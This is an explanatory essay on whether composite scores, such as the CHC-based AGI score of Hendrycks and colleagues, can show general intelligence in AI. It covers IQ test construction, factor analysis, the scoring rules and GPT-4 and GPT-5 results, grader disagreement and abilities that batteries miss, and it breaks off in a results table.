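# Whether Composite Test Scores Can Establish General Intelligence in AI

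## What a composite score is and where the idea comes from

A composite score is one number that summarises how a person or system did on a battery, which is a set of tests that each measure a different ability. IQ is a familiar example. Psychologists have used such scores for about a century. Some AI researchers now use the same method to measure how close a machine is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to match a capable human across the whole range of mental work.

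The best-known attempt is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which uses a battery of ten parts, each worth 10% of the total. Suppose a system earns full marks in nine parts and zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to acquire new information from experience and keep it beyond the current session. It would score 90%, yet its user would have to explain the previous day's decisions and corrections again every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case, compare the condition to amnesia, and advise evaluators to publish the cognitive profile, meaning the separate result for each ability, along with the total.

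Whether 90% fairly describes such a system depends on what a reader wants to conclude from the score. The method comes from human intelligence tests, which have a milder form of the same problem.

### How a human test arrives at one number

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, now in its fifth edition (WAIS-5), is a typical case. An examiner gives it to one person at a time. The smallest unit is the item, such as a word to define or a pattern to complete. Items of one kind make up a subtest, and the person's points on a subtest add up to a raw score.

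A raw score means little without other people's scores on the same items to compare it with. Test publishers therefore collect norms, which are tables of results from a large human sample. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) reports that the WAIS-5 sample was 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, whose mix of age, sex, ethnicity, education and region closely matched the US census. The norms are used to convert each raw score into a scaled score, on which 10 is average for the examinee's age group and 13 is at the 84th percentile. Scaled scores from subtests that measure a similar ability are then combined into an index score, which has an average of 100.

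Pearson's *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale-Fifth Edition Score Report* (2024), a specimen from the test's publisher, works through the steps for a sample examinee, a woman of 70:

| Index | Subtests and scaled scores | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | Similarities 14, Vocabulary 15 | 124 |
| Visual spatial | Block Design 11, Visual Puzzles 10 | 103 |
| Fluid reasoning | Matrix Reasoning 12, Figure Weights 10 | 105 |
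| Working memory | Digit Sequencing 9, Running Digits 10 | 97 |
| Processing speed | Coding 11, Symbol Search 12 | 108 |

Her Full Scale IQ is 111, higher than the 107.4 average of her five indexes, for two reasons. First, the full-scale score uses only seven of the ten subtests: both verbal ones, both fluid reasoning ones, and one from each of the other indexes. Her strong verbal results therefore count for more. Second, the score depends on how rare her total is among the people used to set the norms. She totals 82, while someone exactly average on all seven subtests would total 70. Few people are somewhat above average on so many tests at once, so a modest lead on each gives her a larger lead overall.

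Her score of 111 also doesn't show the 27-point gap between her verbal comprehension and her working memory, a gap found in at most one in twenty people at her level of ability. Psychologists still argue over whether the full-scale score obscures large differences between abilities (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025, *Cognitive Aging Revisited*). None of the five indexes covers long-term memory storage, so even a standard human composite can leave out the ability that the 90% machine lacks. Pearson's brochure *Measure more with WAIS-5* directs clinicians who want to compare ability and memory to a separate test, the Wechsler Memory Scale, whose own norms were collected jointly with those of the WAIS-5.

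### Why one number seemed reasonable

Adding a vocabulary score to a puzzle score makes sense because the two are related. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others that seemed unrelated. Later researchers found the same pattern in almost every set of mental tests they tried. Psychologists call this positive correlation among scores on different cognitive tests the positive manifold.

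Here is an invented example with four tests. A correlation of 0 means that a person's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on another, and a correlation of 1 means that the two scores rise and fall together perfectly.

| | Matrix reasoning | Vocabulary | Mental rotation | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix reasoning | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
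| Mental rotation | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit span | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could reproduce such a table. Here one factor is enough. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor: 0.8 for matrix reasoning, 0.7 for vocabulary, 0.6 for mental rotation and 0.5 for digit span. The correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. For matrix reasoning and vocabulary, that is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which matches the table. The other five pairs match too, so four loadings on one factor reproduce all six correlations. When the factor comes from a broad set of mental tests, psychologists call it the general factor, or g.

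Principal component analysis, a closely related method, assumes no unobserved variable. It finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. For the invented table, this sum captures about 57%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the usual figure in real human data is 40 to 60%. That is a lot for one number, though it leaves roughly half of the differences unaccounted for.

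A general factor in test scores does not establish that there is a single mental ability that some people have more of. Kovacs and Conway (2019), in *What Is IQ?*, note that a general factor follows mathematically from the positive manifold, so finding one adds little to the observation that the tests correlate. Suppose the mind had three independent processes, a, b and c, and suppose one test drew equally on a and b, another on b and c, and a third on a and c. Every pair of tests would share one process and correlate at 0.5. Factor analysis would yield a single general factor with a loading of about 0.71 on each test, even though no process contributes to all three.

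Kovacs and Conway compare g to socioeconomic status, an index that researchers build from income, education and social position. The index summarises a person's income but does not cause it. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, make the same comparison with the Dow Jones average and draw out a consequence for any new battery. If g is a real common cause, any suitable set of tests can measure it and swapping one test for another changes only the precision, whereas if g is an index, a different choice of tests produces a different index. Researchers still dispute which reading is right.

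Another limit, on either reading, is that a factor describes only differences between test-takers. An ability that everyone in the sample had to exactly the same degree would create no correlations, so it would not appear in the analysis even if it were essential.

### Three levels of ability

One factor rarely fits real data as well as it fits the invented table. Suppose someone adds a reading comprehension test with a loading of 0.7. If the general factor were all it shared with the vocabulary test, the two would correlate at 0.49, but the actual figure might be 0.75. The excess suggests that both tests share something verbal that mental rotation lacks. Researchers often find clusters of this kind, and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is the most widely accepted classification of them.

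The theory arranges human abilities in three levels, with general ability at the top, broad abilities below it, and several narrow abilities under each broad one. For example, the broad ability of fluid reasoning, which is solving unfamiliar problems, includes the narrow ability of induction, which is working out the rule behind a set of examples. Visual processing includes spatial scanning, which a person uses to trace a path through a maze. Long-term storage and retrieval includes associative memory, which a person uses to link a new face to a name.

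Neither the number of broad abilities nor the boundaries between them are fixed. Carroll listed eight, while *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* puts the current count at perhaps as many as 20. Recent revisions of the theory split long-term storage and retrieval into two abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues follow the split. As a result, the 90% system is missing an ability altogether, whereas under the older grouping it would have had one weak memory ability.

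The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is named after three people who never wrote it together. In the 1940s, Raymond Cattell separated fluid intelligence from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge a person has already built up. His student John Horn expanded these two abilities to nine or ten broad ones. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and published the three-level arrangement in 1993. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023), by Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who worked with both Horn and Carroll, describes how their work was combined. Horn and Carroll met the test author Richard Woodcock in Dallas in March 1986 in connection with a revision of his test battery. In what McGrew likens to an arranged marriage, Woodcock got the two theorists to accept a joint name in 1999, mainly so that teams working on two overlapping test projects could talk to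 each other.

Horn and Carroll disagreed about the top level. Carroll defended g, though he conceded that it might turn out to be a mathematical artifact, while Horn rejected it as a statistical abstraction. Both disliked the suggestion that they had settled the matter, and McGrew, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural. The AGI score takes from CHC both the list of broad abilities, on which Horn and Carroll largely agreed, and the disputed top level.

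### Measuring the right thing, and judging the result

A composite score is of little use if its tests don't measure the abilities they are said to measure. The degree to which a test does this is called its construct validity. For example, Block Design, in which the examinee copies patterns with coloured blocks, is supposed to measure visual-spatial ability. If the examinee has a hand tremor, a low score partly reflects the tremor rather than visual-spatial ability. Pearson offers a Nonmotor Index for this reason.

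Psychologists gather evidence for construct validity indirectly, because they cannot observe an ability and compare it with the score. One method is to check that a test agrees with others for the same ability. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman report that full-scale scores on the WAIS-5 correlate at 0.92 with those on the previous edition and at 0.87 with those on the children's version. Correlations that high show that the tests measure nearly the same thing, but not what that thing is, since a flaw shared by all the tests would also raise the correlations. Another method is to test groups whose abilities clinicians already know something about. Pearson's *WAIS-5 “By the numbers”* (2025) lists studies of people with mild dementia, brain injuries and intellectual giftedness, among others. All of this evidence comes from humans and supports conclusions about them.

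A valid test can be used to rank test-takers against one another (norm-referenced) or to establish whether each one meets a standard (criterion-referenced). A driving test applies a standard, so everyone who takes it on a given day could pass, or everyone could fail. IQ is a rank, so it depends on the comparison group. The 70-year-old woman's raw score of 30 on Symbol Search, a speed test, earns her a 12 compared with people her own age but only an 8 compared with people aged 20 to 34.

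The confusion can have grave results when an institution treats a rank as a standard. In 2002 the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability, which clinicians diagnose partly from an IQ about two standard deviations below average, or roughly 70. Americans' performance on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade for most of a century, so old norms inflate the scores of people who take the test today. Professional guidelines therefore call for subtracting 0.3 points for every year since the publisher collected the norms, a correction that can move a defendant across the cutoff with no change in his answers. In the newest data, the rise has slowed to 1.2 points a decade, and Winter, Trudel and Kaufman ask whether courts should reconsider the correction.

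The AGI score is meant to measure systems against a standard. A score of 100% represents the proficiency of a well-educated adult, and any number of systems could reach it.

### What someone might conclude from a high score

People draw at least three conclusions from composites of this kind, and each needs different support.

The most modest claim based on a composite score is that system A is more capable than system B. This needs only a ranking. If A does at least as well as B on every part of the battery and better on some, A ranks higher however the evaluators weight the parts. OpenAI's GPT-5 meets this condition against its predecessor GPT-4 in the results that Hendrycks and colleagues published, with a composite score of 57% to GPT-4's 27%. If each system leads on some parts, the order can depend on the weights, and the composite then reflects a decision about which abilities matter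 more.

A stronger conclusion is that a system is nearing human level. Ranking machines against each other can't show this, since the best of a weak group may still be far below human level. Evaluators need a human standard, tests that measure the same abilities in machines as in people, and some reason to think that the gap in points reflects how far the system is from human level. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but both scored 0% for long-term memory storage. A system at 90% might need a month of engineering to gain the last ten points, or it might need a new idea.

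The strongest conclusion is that a system has general intelligence, but "general" has two meanings. Hendrycks and colleagues use it to mean having the whole range of abilities that an educated adult has. By that definition, the 90% system lacks general intelligence because it is missing a whole ability. Krakauer points out that in psychology, general intelligence refers to the correlations between abilities, not simply to how many there are. Those correlations exist only across a population of test-takers, so a claim that one system has general intelligence in this sense needs evidence from many systems, however high that system's own scores are.

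## How the CHC-based AGI score is built

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as versatile and proficient as those of a well-educated adult. A system must therefore perform well across a broad range of abilities, not just a few. The comparison is with one capable person rather than the pooled knowledge of every expert, and it covers only mental abilities, so lacking a body doesn't lower a system's score. A score of 100% still requires mastering everything the battery tests, which is more than a college degree guarantees.

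The score is out of 100 points, with up to 10 for each of the battery's ten abilities. Each ability is divided into parts, many of them narrow abilities from CHC theory, and each part is worth a fixed number of points.

| Ability (10 points each) | Parts and their points |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Commonsense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading comprehension 3, writing 3, English usage 3 |
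| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 |
| Working memory | Textual 2, auditory 2, visual 4, cross-modal 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associative 4, meaningful 3, verbatim 3 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, spatial scanning 1 |
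| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, phonetic coding 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 |
| Speed | Ten tests, such as reading speed and reaction time, 1 each |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the ten abilities equally. In people, on-the-spot reasoning (the battery's name for fluid reasoning) predicts performance on many other tests, which could justify giving it extra weight, but the researchers doubt that the same holds for AI systems. Points are divided less evenly within an ability. Visual working memory gets 4 points because the reading and listening tests already cover some textual and auditory working memory. The researchers do not explain other differences, such as why transcribing speech is worth four times as much as planning.

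### Scoring on-the-spot reasoning

The paper's appendices give sample items for every part and, in many cases, a pass mark. The grader tests the system on these items, compares its results with any pass mark given, and awards the points.

For deduction, one sample item concerns Mark, who spent last night either at the gym or visiting his teacher. If he drove, he didn't go to the gym. He would visit the teacher only by appointment, and he had none. So he went to the gym, and therefore he didn't drive. An accuracy of 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a public collection of such problems, matches human performance and is enough for both points. The grader must also check, for instance by rewording the questions, that the system hasn't memorised the answers.

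Induction carries the most weight, at 4 points, and is tested with Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each item is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker works out the rule that completes it. Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets of these puzzles, each in two formats: pictures and verbal descriptions. For each format, they average the system's percentiles on the two sets, relative to a human population. An average below the 50th percentile earns no points, one from the 50th up to the 90th earns 1, and anything higher earns 2. A system that averages in the 40th percentile on pictures and the 92nd on descriptions would get 2 of the 4 points.

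GPT-5 also got 2 of the 4, probably in much the same way. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that models did worse than most people on the pictures but scored 15 to 40 points higher on the descriptions, which put the top models ahead of most people. They conclude that the models struggle mainly with seeing the puzzle rather than with working out the rule. Khoja is also a co-author of the AGI paper.

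Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know or believe. In the sample item, Mary takes a can of crisps to the supermarket till, and the crisps inside are mouldy. The question is whether she is likely to know about the mould. A system must match human accuracy on two public benchmarks (87.5% and 85.4%) to earn the 2 points.

In an example planning problem, a traveller has 14 days to spend 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik. The traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and direct flights run only between London and each of the other two cities. The stays add up to 16 days, so the plan works only if each travel day counts for both cities. The solution is to spend days 1 to 7 in Reykjavik, days 7 to 10 in London and days 10 to 14 in Bucharest. To earn the single point for planning, a system must score at least 90% on each of two benchmarks.

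The last point, for adaptation, depends on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. Making fewer than 15 errors earns the point. GPT-5 did not earn it, but got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, which brought its reasoning total to 7 out of 10.

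### Scoring long-term memory storage

The tests of long-term memory storage share one procedure. The grader gives the system new information and ends the session. After a delay, the grader opens a new session, with internet search and other external tools switched off, and asks about the information. The session must be new because a language model can reread anything earlier in the current conversation, which would test working memory instead. The delay is 48 hours' worth of experiences for most items and a week's worth for a few.

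Associative memory links things that had no previous connection. Pairing items across pictures, sound and text is worth 2 points. For example, the grader might show the system several faces with names, then later show one of the faces and ask who it is. Another point is for remembering a user's preferences without a reminder. A user might ask the system to always use the Oxford comma, then request new writing a week later and check whether its lists use the comma. The fourth point is for remembering procedures, such as a made-up cipher that the system must apply later when given only the cipher's name.

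Meaningful memory requires the system to recall only the gist of a story, a film and past conversations, for 1 point each. The grader might give the system a new 3,000-word story and later ask about the plot and the characters' motives. The conversation test includes recalling which of two topics came up first. Verbatim memory requires exact recall of a short text such as a phone number or limerick, a set of words or images, and a visual design such as a circuit diagram, also for 1 point each.

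Of these nine parts, only the recall of sets has a numerical pass mark. The system must name at least 90% of the items in the set, and at least 90% of the items it names must be correct. With a list of 20 words, a system that recalled 18 and added two that weren't on the list would just pass. For the other eight parts, the grader decides what is good enough. For example, the appendix has no rule for whether a system earns the point if it remembers the Oxford comma but forgets how the user signs emails.

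### The results of October 2025

Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025. They ran GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which switches automatically between answering at once and reasoning first.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Culture (1 of 2) |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | None |
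| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Induction (2 of 4), adaptation (0 of 1) |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Auditory (0 of 2), visual (1 of 4), cross-modal (1 of 2) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | All parts |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | Fluency (4 of 6), hallucinations (0 of 4) |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | Perception (2 of 4), generation (2 of 3), reasoning (0 of 2), scanning (0 of 1) |
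| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Voice (2 of 3), phonetic coding, rhythm and musical judgement (0 of 1 each) |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Seven of the ten tests |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

An early version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, and some later papers still quote that figure.

GPT-4 scored zero for visual and auditory processing because it could not take in or produce images or sound, and it lost points in other areas for the same reason. Visual and auditory processing are worth 20 points together, and 8 of the 10 points for working memory and 2 of the 4 for induction also depend on images or sound, so a system that handles only text can't score above 70%.

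GPT-4's zero for reasoning has a different cause, since the model could read many of the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe its on-the-spot reasoning as negligible. But because of the pass marks, a zero doesn't mean GPT-4 got every question wrong. A system that solved Raven's puzzles slightly less well than the average person would also get zero for induction.

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because, as Khoja and Hiscott explain, the models are "frozen" after training. Using them doesn't change what they have learned, so each new session starts from the same point. Developers can supply old material again through a long context window, the text a model can read at once, but the test's rules exclude that workaround.

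GPT-5's smaller zeros mostly reflect strict pass marks or slow handling of images and sound:

- **Hallucinations.** The pass mark is an error rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that the model must answer without searching. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30%.
- **Visual reasoning.** A system must score above 80% on all five of the listed benchmarks. On part of one of them, SPACE, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people averaged 88.9%.
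- **Speed.** GPT-5 read, wrote and calculated faster than people but was slow with images, sound and a mouse pointer. It also sometimes reasoned at length about simple tasks, and that time counts against it.

The paper gives GPT-5 zeros in phonetic coding, rhythm and musical judgement, and says only that the model's hearing is incomplete. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that the large AI companies gave audio a low priority.

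Nobody appears to have published a score on this battery for any later model. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of AGI, still relies on the 2025 results. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 to do better in an agentic harness, the software that gives a model tools and keeps its notes, but offers no measurement. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, has a dashboard that ranks newer models by their average results in text, vision and risk, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The dashboard uses different tests, so its averages can't be used as AGI scores. The 57% therefore describes one model from August 2025 and doesn't show how the best systems of late 2026 would score.

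In October 2025, Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. A model scoring above 95% would need more than half the points for long-term memory storage, because the other nine abilities are worth only 90% in total.

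### Why two graders could reach different totals

Hendrycks and colleagues say their battery is a specification of tasks, not a dataset. It describes each ability, gives examples and lets the grader choose the best tests available. A dataset is a fixed list of questions and answers, which a computer can mark the same way every time. They prefer a specification because datasets usually cover only part of an ability, and because a specification can include better tests as researchers develop them.

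This approach makes scores less repeatable. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at different scores, and leave readers to judge whether a grader's decisions are reasonable. They don't report how closely independent graders agree, or include margins of error in their tables.

Some pass marks leave more room for judgement than they seem to. The mark for deduction is sufficient, so a system that reaches it and passes the checks for memorisation earns the points. The marks for theory of mind and planning are only necessary, so a system that reaches them may still fail if the grader finds other evidence against it. Natural speech, worth 2 points, has no numerical pass mark, and the grader listens for whether the voice sounds robotic.

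A strict grader might think GPT-5's voice sounds robotic and find its theory of mind and planning unreliable outside the benchmarks. That grader could withhold 5 points without breaking any rule in the appendices, lowering the reported score from 57% to 52%.

Outsiders also can't rerun the induction test exactly, because the puzzles are private. That helps keep the answers out of training data, but anyone repeating the measurement has to find other puzzles for those 4 points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also points out that the definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough, so two graders could disagree about this before running any tests.

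The scale would be coarse even if graders agreed on everything. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 43.8% on the same part of SPACE on which GPT-5 later scored 70.8%. Both scores are below the pass mark of 80%, so this large improvement on the benchmark adds nothing to the AGI score. But a model that cut its hallucination rate only slightly, from 6% to 4%, would pass the hallucination test and earn 4 points, as many as GPT-5 earned for all of visual processing.

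Many parts of the score are worth one point each, regardless of their practical importance. Planning counts as much as moving a mouse pointer quickly, or as the letters-and-words test, which includes counting the r's in "raspberry". Under other rules, a system can have gaps without losing points. For example, it gets full marks for science if it is proficient in two of physics, chemistry and biology, even if it knows nothing about the third.

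The human standard also varies from test to test. A speed test requires only the average performance of a well-educated adult. In science, the usual standard is a 5, the top grade, on an American Advanced Placement exam, which often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better. Full marks for induction require the 90th percentile, and a person at the median would get half. Hendrycks and colleagues don't give a total for any actual person, so it is unclear how close a typical well-educated adult would come to 100%.

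Finally, the total depends on where one ability ends and the next begins, because each gets 10 points whatever its size. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. The effect is easy to calculate from their published results by merging some of the abilities, averaging the merged scores and giving every remaining ability an equal share:

| Grouping | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
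|---|---|---|
| Ten abilities, as published | 27% | 57% |
| Nine, with memory storage and retrieval merged | 28% | 61% |
| Eight, with knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics merged | 19% | 47% |

Both alternatives are defensible. Older versions of CHC theory treated storage and retrieval as one ability, and the other merger combines three subjects that people learn largely at school. GPT-5's score varies by 14 points across the three groupings, with the same test results.

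## Which abilities a battery leaves out

Most of the abilities in the AGI score come from CHC theory, which is based on factor analysis of people's test scores. Factor analysis detects only differences between people, so it can miss an ability that nearly all healthy adults share, even if every task depends on it.

### How a necessary ability can disappear

Suppose that tests of vocabulary, puzzles and arithmetic each need a separate skill, and that all three also need the ability to keep the instructions in mind. People who can do this score whatever their skills allow. People who can't do it score zero, however skilled they are. Here are invented results for five people:

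| Person | Keeps instructions in mind | Vocabulary | Puzzles | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Ben | Yes | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Carla | Yes | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| David | Yes | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ellen | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among the first four people, Ana and Ben have the same vocabulary score, but Ana is weak at puzzles and Ben is strong. The same is true of Carla and David. In this group, a person's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on another, so all three correlations are 0 and there is no common factor to find. A researcher would conclude that the tests have nothing in common, although all four people needed the ability they share to score any points.

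Once Ellen joins the sample, every correlation rises to 0.83, and factor analysis yields a general factor with a loading of about 0.91 on each test. The only change is that the sample now includes someone who lacks the ability.

In a real sample, people like Ellen would be rare. If one adult in a thousand lacked the ability and the rest resembled the first four, the correlations would be about 0.02. Even with 2,020 people, the size of the WAIS-5 norming sample, a researcher couldn't distinguish correlations that small from zero.

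Most real abilities vary by degree. Healthy people differ in how well they remember new information, so CHC theory includes long-term memory storage. But these differences give little idea of what happens to a person who can't form new memories at all. The evidence for that comes from people with brain damage.

### High scores with an ability missing

In 1953 a man known as H.M. had an operation for epilepsy that destroyed part of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, on both sides. When a psychologist examined him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and had no memory of the doctor he had just been talking to. Yet Scoville and Milner reported in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957) that his full-scale IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation. It was still 112 when he was in his early seventies, according to *Compensating for Language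 Deficits in Amnesia I*.

His IQ test, like the WAIS-5, had no task that measured long-term memory storage. Defining a word draws on old knowledge, and repeating a list of digits requires remembering them for only a few seconds.

Other patients have the same combination of scores. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* describes seven people with hippocampal damage who had an average IQ of 105 and only had problems with memory. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* includes a patient who was studying for a PhD when an illness damaged his hippocampi. His verbal IQ was 116, but his memory loss forced him to give up the degree.

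A separate memory test does detect this kind of damage. *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* describes three patients with IQs of 84, 94 and 98, whose general memory scores were 57, 63 and 73 on a scale where 100 is average. The AGI score includes long-term memory storage, so H.M.'s problem would lower it by up to 10 points.

Damage to the frontal lobes can be harder to detect. In 1985 Eslinger and Damasio described a patient known as EVR, who had been a successful accountant. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) recount that surgery for a brain tumour at 35 damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. His intellect and memory remained above average, and he did very well on many neuropsychological tests. But he drifted through several jobs, went bankrupt in a risky venture and divorced twice in two years, according to *Executive function in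 high-functioning autism*. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours. *Economic and social values in the brain* adds that he would discuss each one's seating plan and menu.

Clinicians call this mismatch between normal test results and impaired everyday behaviour the frontal paradox, as *Neurobehavioral Abnormalities Associated with Executive Dysfunction after Traumatic Brain Injury* explains. One plausible reason is that a test supplies much of what the patient lacks. The examiner sets the goal, explains the rules and says when to stop, whereas EVR had to decide for himself when he knew enough about a restaurant.

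Researchers have since developed tests that come closer to everyday decisions. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex played a board game, Four-in-a-Row, worse than both healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere. They looked fewer moves ahead and overlooked important features of the board. They did no worse than the other groups on a simpler two-step task, but hardly anyone in any group seemed to plan during it. A task that appears to test planning can therefore fail to detect a planning problem.

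The AGI score's single point for planning depends partly on problems like planning a trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik, which state the goal and every constraint in advance. A system with difficulties like EVR's might well earn that point.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

A list of abilities can be based on evidence other than differences between healthy people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper from March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients to list ten faculties that they expect a system to need to be both highly general and highly capable. Eight are building blocks, while problem solving and social cognition combine several of the others.

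| DeepMind faculty | Examples of what it includes | Nearest parts of the AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Seeing, hearing, taking in text | Visual and auditory processing, reading |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and computer actions | Writing, voice, visual generation, pointer speed |
| Attention | Ignoring distractions, noticing changes | No separate part; some in working memory and speed |
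| Learning | Learning by association, reward, imitation and practice | Long-term memory storage, adaptation |
| Memory | Facts, events, skills, planned actions | General knowledge, memory storage and retrieval |
| Reasoning | Deduction, induction, analogy | On-the-spot reasoning, mathematics |
| Metacognition | Judging one's own confidence, noticing errors | Avoiding hallucinations, in part |
| Executive functions | Keeping to a goal, planning, resisting habits | Planning, adaptation, working memory |
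| Problem solving | Solving unfamiliar, mathematical and everyday problems | Induction, mathematics, commonsense, visual reasoning |
| Social cognition | Reading social cues, theory of mind, negotiation | Theory of mind, commonsense, image captioning |
| None (measured separately) | Speed | Speed |

Most of the overlap is in knowledge, reasoning and perception. The differences are larger for five of DeepMind's faculties.

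**Attention.** An assistant revising a contract has to ignore irrelevant clauses but still notice if the client emails to cancel the deal. The AGI score includes tasks that draw on attention, such as finding a target quickly in a page of text or following pictures and sounds at the same time. No part of the score separately measures the ability to ignore a distraction or react to an unexpected change.

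**Metacognition.** A system with well-calibrated confidence would be right about 70% of the time when it said it was 70% sure. The closest part of the AGI score is the hallucination test, which counts false answers. A system could pass that test by declining to answer whenever it had any doubt, even if it couldn't say how sure it was.

**Executive functions** regulate other abilities in pursuit of a goal. Burnell and colleagues include working memory among them, while the AGI score treats it as a separate ability. No part of the AGI score specifically tests whether a system can keep to a goal over a long task or resist a habitual response. A system that could neither plan nor adapt to a changed rule would lose only 2 points.

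**Learning.** Burnell and colleagues distinguish learning from memory. A system that can recall old facts but can't update them has a learning problem, while one that learns a fact and later loses it has a memory problem. On the AGI score, either system could get zero for long-term memory storage, and the total wouldn't show which problem it had. The memory tests cover new associations and procedures, but not learning by imitation or improving with practice.

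**Social cognition.** Hendrycks and colleagues say their battery covers interpersonal skills in several places. Besides the theory of mind test, they count understanding other people's feelings under commonsense and recognising facial expressions under image captioning. Burnell and colleagues also include cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. Working out whether Mary knows about the mouldy crisps, as in the theory of mind test, is very different from settling a dispute between two colleagues.

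DeepMind covers these faculties at greater length but has so far only proposed how to measure them. Its paper gives profiles only for hypothetical systems and notes large gaps in the available tests for attention, metacognition, learning and social cognition. A battery assembled from existing benchmarks would therefore tend to leave out the same abilities as the AGI score, whichever list of faculties it started from.

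Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list because it is only partly a mental ability. A system may solve a problem quickly because it chose a good strategy, or because it runs on fast hardware with a good network connection. They still want evaluators to measure speed for every faculty, because it affects how useful a system is. A self-driving car is no use if it recognises a hazard too late, and an assistant that books a flight in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

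The AGI score gives speed as much weight as reasoning, so a company could raise a model's total by buying faster chips. Without the speed tests, GPT-5 would have 54 of the remaining 90 points, or 60%, and GPT-4 would stay at 27%.

### Tests from neuropsychology

Clinicians developed many neuropsychological tests to find specific problems that a general test might miss. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted three of these tests for AI and gave them to ten models from 2025. The AGI score also uses two of the three, the Raven's Progressive Matrices puzzles for induction and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for adaptation.

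The third was a test of spatial working memory. The player opens boxes one at a time to find a token. Each time the player finds one, another appears in a box that hasn't yet held a token, until every box has held one. The hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token. The score is the share of tokens found multiplied by the share of guesses that were not avoidable errors, such as reopening a box known to be empty. A player who found 6 of 8 tokens and made 10 avoidable errors in 40 guesses would score 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56.

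In this version of the card test, the rule changes after five correct matches in a row. The score for each rule is 5 divided by the number of guesses the player took. Even an excellent player usually scores below 1, because it takes a wrong guess or two to discover the new rule.

The models saw a full record of their earlier moves at every turn. Eleven people took the box and card tests both with and without such a record. The table shows results from the hard versions with the record, for four of the ten models and for people. The human figure for Raven's puzzles comes from an earlier study that used the same set of pictures.

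| Task | People | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, text only | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
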